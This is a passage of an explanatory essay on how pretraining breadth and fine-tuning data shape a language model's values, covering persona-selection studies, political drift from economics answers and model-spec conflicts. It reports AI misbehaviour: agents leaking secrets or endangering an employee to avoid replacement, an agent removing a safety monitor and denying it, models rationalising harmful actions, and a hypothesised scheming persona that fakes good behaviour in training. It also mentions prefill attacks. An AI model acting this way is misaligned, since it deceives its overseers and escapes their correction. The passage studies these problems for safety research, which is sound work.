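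Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to a commitment to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of America. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed.

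The experiment shows that the documents a model has already been trained on can determine what it learns from identical examples. It also weakens the pessimistic conclusion, since stating a reason was enough to resolve the ambiguity. But the experiment varied the content of the added documents, not the breadth of the corpus, so it does not test the second premise.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of stating the same five rules: on their own, with explanations of the values behind them, and with many detailed subrules. With the bare rules, a Qwen2.5 model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules lowered this to 12% and explanations to 2%. An explanation may help because it also covers cases the rule's author didn't foresee.

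Even when the pretraining corpus is fixed, the same fine-tuning examples can have different effects on a model's values. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied copies of Olmo 3 and Apertus saved at different points in pretraining. The training text was in random order, so later copies had trained on more text of the same kind. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original method for producing emergent misalignment, made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer.

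They also took two copies of the larger Olmo 3, trained on 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, and gave both the same general post-training, which included 1,000 safety examples. On a test of whether a model stays safe after an attacker writes the first words of its answer, the earlier copy scored 53% and the later one 21%. Wen and colleagues had picked these two because they differed on simpler tests, so the gap isn't typical. It still shows that someone could know the corpus and every post-training example and be badly wrong about the finished model.

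### Can breadth make the right persona easier to find?

Broad data may help as well as hinder efforts to specify a model's values, because a model can't select a persona it has never learned to represent. In another test, Wen and colleagues gave Olmo 3 between 90 and 102 facts about a historical figure, such as the name of his dog or an alias he used when travelling. Each fact was too generic to identify him on its own, but together they could fit only one person. From two trillion training tokens onward, the model correctly named one of the figures, Hitler, about 90% of the time, which it could do because its corpus had described him.

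If an ideal adviser is as recognisable as Hitler, a few hundred examples might be enough to pick out that persona among very many others. But few characters are as thoroughly documented as Hitler, and recognising a persona isn't enough to answer as that persona would. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, such as who Hitler's doctor was, accuracy varied between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next. A model might similarly recognise the intended adviser but fail to work out what that adviser would say to the nurse.

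Marks and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. A network that learns from rewards alone, like those that mastered Go without human games, can arrive at any strategy that scores well. A language model can already simulate people, and reusing that ability is probably the easiest way to fit the post-training examples. The researchers therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come mostly from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If they're right, training on human text narrows the possibilities from any strategy to roughly human characters, although broader text increases the number of those characters.

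### How 200 economics answers changed a model's politics

Fine-tuning a model on one subject shows how it behaves in cases its examples don't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained three copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers, one with left-leaning answers and one with balanced answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, never mentioned a party or politician, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

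The researchers then asked the model about subjects the training had not covered, including criminal justice, medicine and the environment, and had GPT-4.1 score the political lean of the replies from 0 to 1. On average, training on right-leaning answers moved the model 0.19 to the right, and training on left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. Results were broadly similar with judge models from three other developers and in tests that used no judge. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

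Ordinary business data had similar effects. Just 50 workplace answers that stressed structural causes and the affected employee's perspective moved GPT-4.1 almost as far left as the left-leaning economics data did. A company that wanted only a human resources assistant could easily change the model's view of prison sentences too.

A free-market economist can favour long or short prison sentences, so the training data didn't determine the model's view on sentencing. The model seems to have inferred one from which views usually go together in its corpus. Suppose half of all writers favour longer prison sentences, but 90% of free-market writers do. Learning that the Assistant is a free-market writer should then raise the probability that the model favours longer sentences from 50% to 90%. A broader corpus with more libertarians who oppose prison would weaken this correlation, and so reduce the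 side effect on the model's view of sentencing.

However, a single political identity doesn't explain all the results. Training on right-leaning economics raised the model's extremity score from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, and from 0.09 to 0.28 on the corresponding right-wing prompts. A consistent conservative wouldn't become more open to left-wing extremism, so the training probably also weakened the model's general caution.

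Graham and colleagues tried to limit the spread by mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant conversations. This roughly halved the shift in the left-leaning model, but that model still differed significantly from the original in all ten subject areas, while the right-leaning model did so in only two. Neutral conversations can't rule out a left-leaning Assistant, because someone with left-wing views can answer a question about spreadsheets like anyone else. The mixture may have worked better against the right-leaning shift because models' ordinary answers already lean slightly left, but the study didn't test this.

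A developer could have predicted the direction of most of these changes. Showing the original model five of the training examples in a prompt usually shifted its answers in the same direction, though by less. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) also reports that training on one value affects others in similar ways across models. The balanced economics answers were an exception, because they unexpectedly moved GPT-4.1 to the right. These results concern fine-tuning, not the breadth of the pretraining data.

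### Did GPT-4 solve part of the problem?

Underspecification is an old worry in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated it with a wish to get one's mother away from the centre of a burning building. A system that grants the wish literally might throw her out of the building, but the person making the wish also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things that nobody would think to list.

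In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of this problem easier than MIRI had suggested. He distinguished between a system that understands human values internally and one that people can ask how good an outcome is. GPT-4 answered such questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and it usually did what users meant, not just what they literally said. A developer who wants to protect pupils no longer has to define bullying, harm or friendship in code. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about these things, and he accepted that making an AI care might still be hard.

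The strongest argument that broad data makes a model's values easier to specify is that it gives the model a better grasp of the concepts involved. For example, a model learns what "bullying" covers from novels, court records and parents' complaints, and it would learn a cruder idea from a narrower corpus.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the original argument. He said he had always expected a superintelligent system to predict human judgments well, and that the difficulty was getting the system's preferences to reflect the full complexity of human values. Others defended this distinction by pointing out that failed predictions help correct a system's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. A system that misunderstands chemistry will make wrong predictions, but one that doesn't care about pupils can still understand schools perfectly well.

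Critics answered that training can correct preferences too, since developers choose what to reward. If developers penalise a model whenever it puts a friendship ahead of a pupil's interests, it will be penalised for bad priorities as much as for false beliefs. The reply was that a model with some other aim might work out what its trainers wanted, behave well in training for that reason, and earn the same reward. This is a version of the argument from breadth in which the persona that fits every example is a scheming one.

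The persona account blurs the line Yudkowsky drew between predicting and preferring. If an assistant works by predicting what a good adviser would say and then saying it, what it has learned about good advisers directly shapes its behaviour. But this holds only while the model is using the good adviser persona, and a model can represent a value accurately without acting on it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had admitted that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A model able to do that could presumably also explain why it was wrong.

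Barnett therefore seems right that stating ordinary values has become much easier, and his critics seem right that this doesn't guarantee the model will act on them. They disagree mainly about how much of the original problem consisted of stating those values.

### Traits that people rarely have

Yudkowsky also argued that a very powerful system needs to accept correction and avoid large side effects more than it needs everyday moral judgments. People seldom live by these principles, he said, so human writing contains few examples of them. Others replied that people do write about these ideas, and that accepting correction is close to the familiar idea of continuing to do what someone asks.

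Marks and colleagues reach a similar view from the persona account. They list several traits that an AI might need but that few fictional characters have, including comfort with being switched off or modified, comfort with having no lasting memory, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. Their advice to add stories about well-behaved AI matters most for these traits, because they rarely appear in ordinary text. They see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a character with these traits.

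Training on examples alone may select the wrong persona. Suppose developers train the Assistant to say that it doesn't mind being switched off. A character at peace with being switched off would say this, but so would one hiding its fear. Most people in books who face death do mind, so the second character may fit the pretraining data better. Marks and colleagues raise the same concern about training a model to deny that it has emotions or moral status, since this might teach it that the Assistant is lying.

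More human text of the usual kinds would do little to help, since the missing trait is rare in almost all of it. But some human traditions come close to it. Li and colleagues also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to write a specification that encouraged calm about being replaced. They trained models on documents about the specification, then on simple conversations that followed it. In the test, each model played a company's email agent that learned it might be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates less, to 48% and 14%.

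The documents made each example more effective, but with up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 did almost as well without them if the examples included reasoning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), added text helped less with principles missing from the later fine-tuning when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those principles with descriptions. To teach a rare trait, developers may need stories in which an AI shows it, as well as essays in its favour.

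### Broad data doesn't choose between moralities

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows which values the model should have. People disagree about this, and better training methods can't resolve their disagreement. If 60% of writers would report the teacher's friend and 40% would stay silent, a broad corpus records both views. The developer could have the model follow the majority, match the 60–40 split, or leave the choice to the teacher, and counting texts can't show which policy is right.

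A narrow corpus can hide this choice but doesn't remove it. If every text in the corpus supports reporting, the model may behave very predictably, but only because someone has already excluded writing by people who would disagree.

Written principles also leave much of the choice open. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 generated requests that each set two values against each other. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price because of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit. In over 70,000 cases, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

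The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. Requests that divided the 12 models were 5 to 13 times as likely as other requests to make all five violate the spec. Some of these requests exposed conflicting principles. For example, a model can't always assume that users have good intentions and also refuse everything that might help a dangerous user. Three models that judged whether replies followed the spec agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

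Zhang and colleagues used values taken from Claude's conversations to build requests that would cause conflict, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. The researchers also caution that pretraining data and other parts of training may have caused some of the differences. Still, conflicts between written principles would remain even if every model were pretrained on the same corpus.

### Relying on judgment where instructions run out

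OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 to rely less on detailed instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version drops most of the old style rules and has five core values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

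Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the revised Model Spec warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, and that one that privately decides what people "really" want takes away their control. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction of their regret as their decision. OpenAI had already explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because that would mean adjudicating morality.

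A model that leaves decisions to the user avoids some moral choices but still has to make others. If the teacher asks for help writing a cheerful message to the friend, respect for the teacher's wishes is a reason not to mention the pupils' safety, while minimising harm is a reason to raise it. The five values come with no formula for weighing them, so the model's answer will depend on what it has learned about how sensible people handle such cases. A specification that relies on judgment therefore depends more on the pretraining corpus than a list of rules does.

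The examples in the document could settle some of this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. On the persona account, this is a serious weakness, because training on an answer that every reasonable character would give can't favour one character over another. The useful examples are the ones decent people disagree about, and OpenAI would have to take sides to write them. According to Constantin, OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck and admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.
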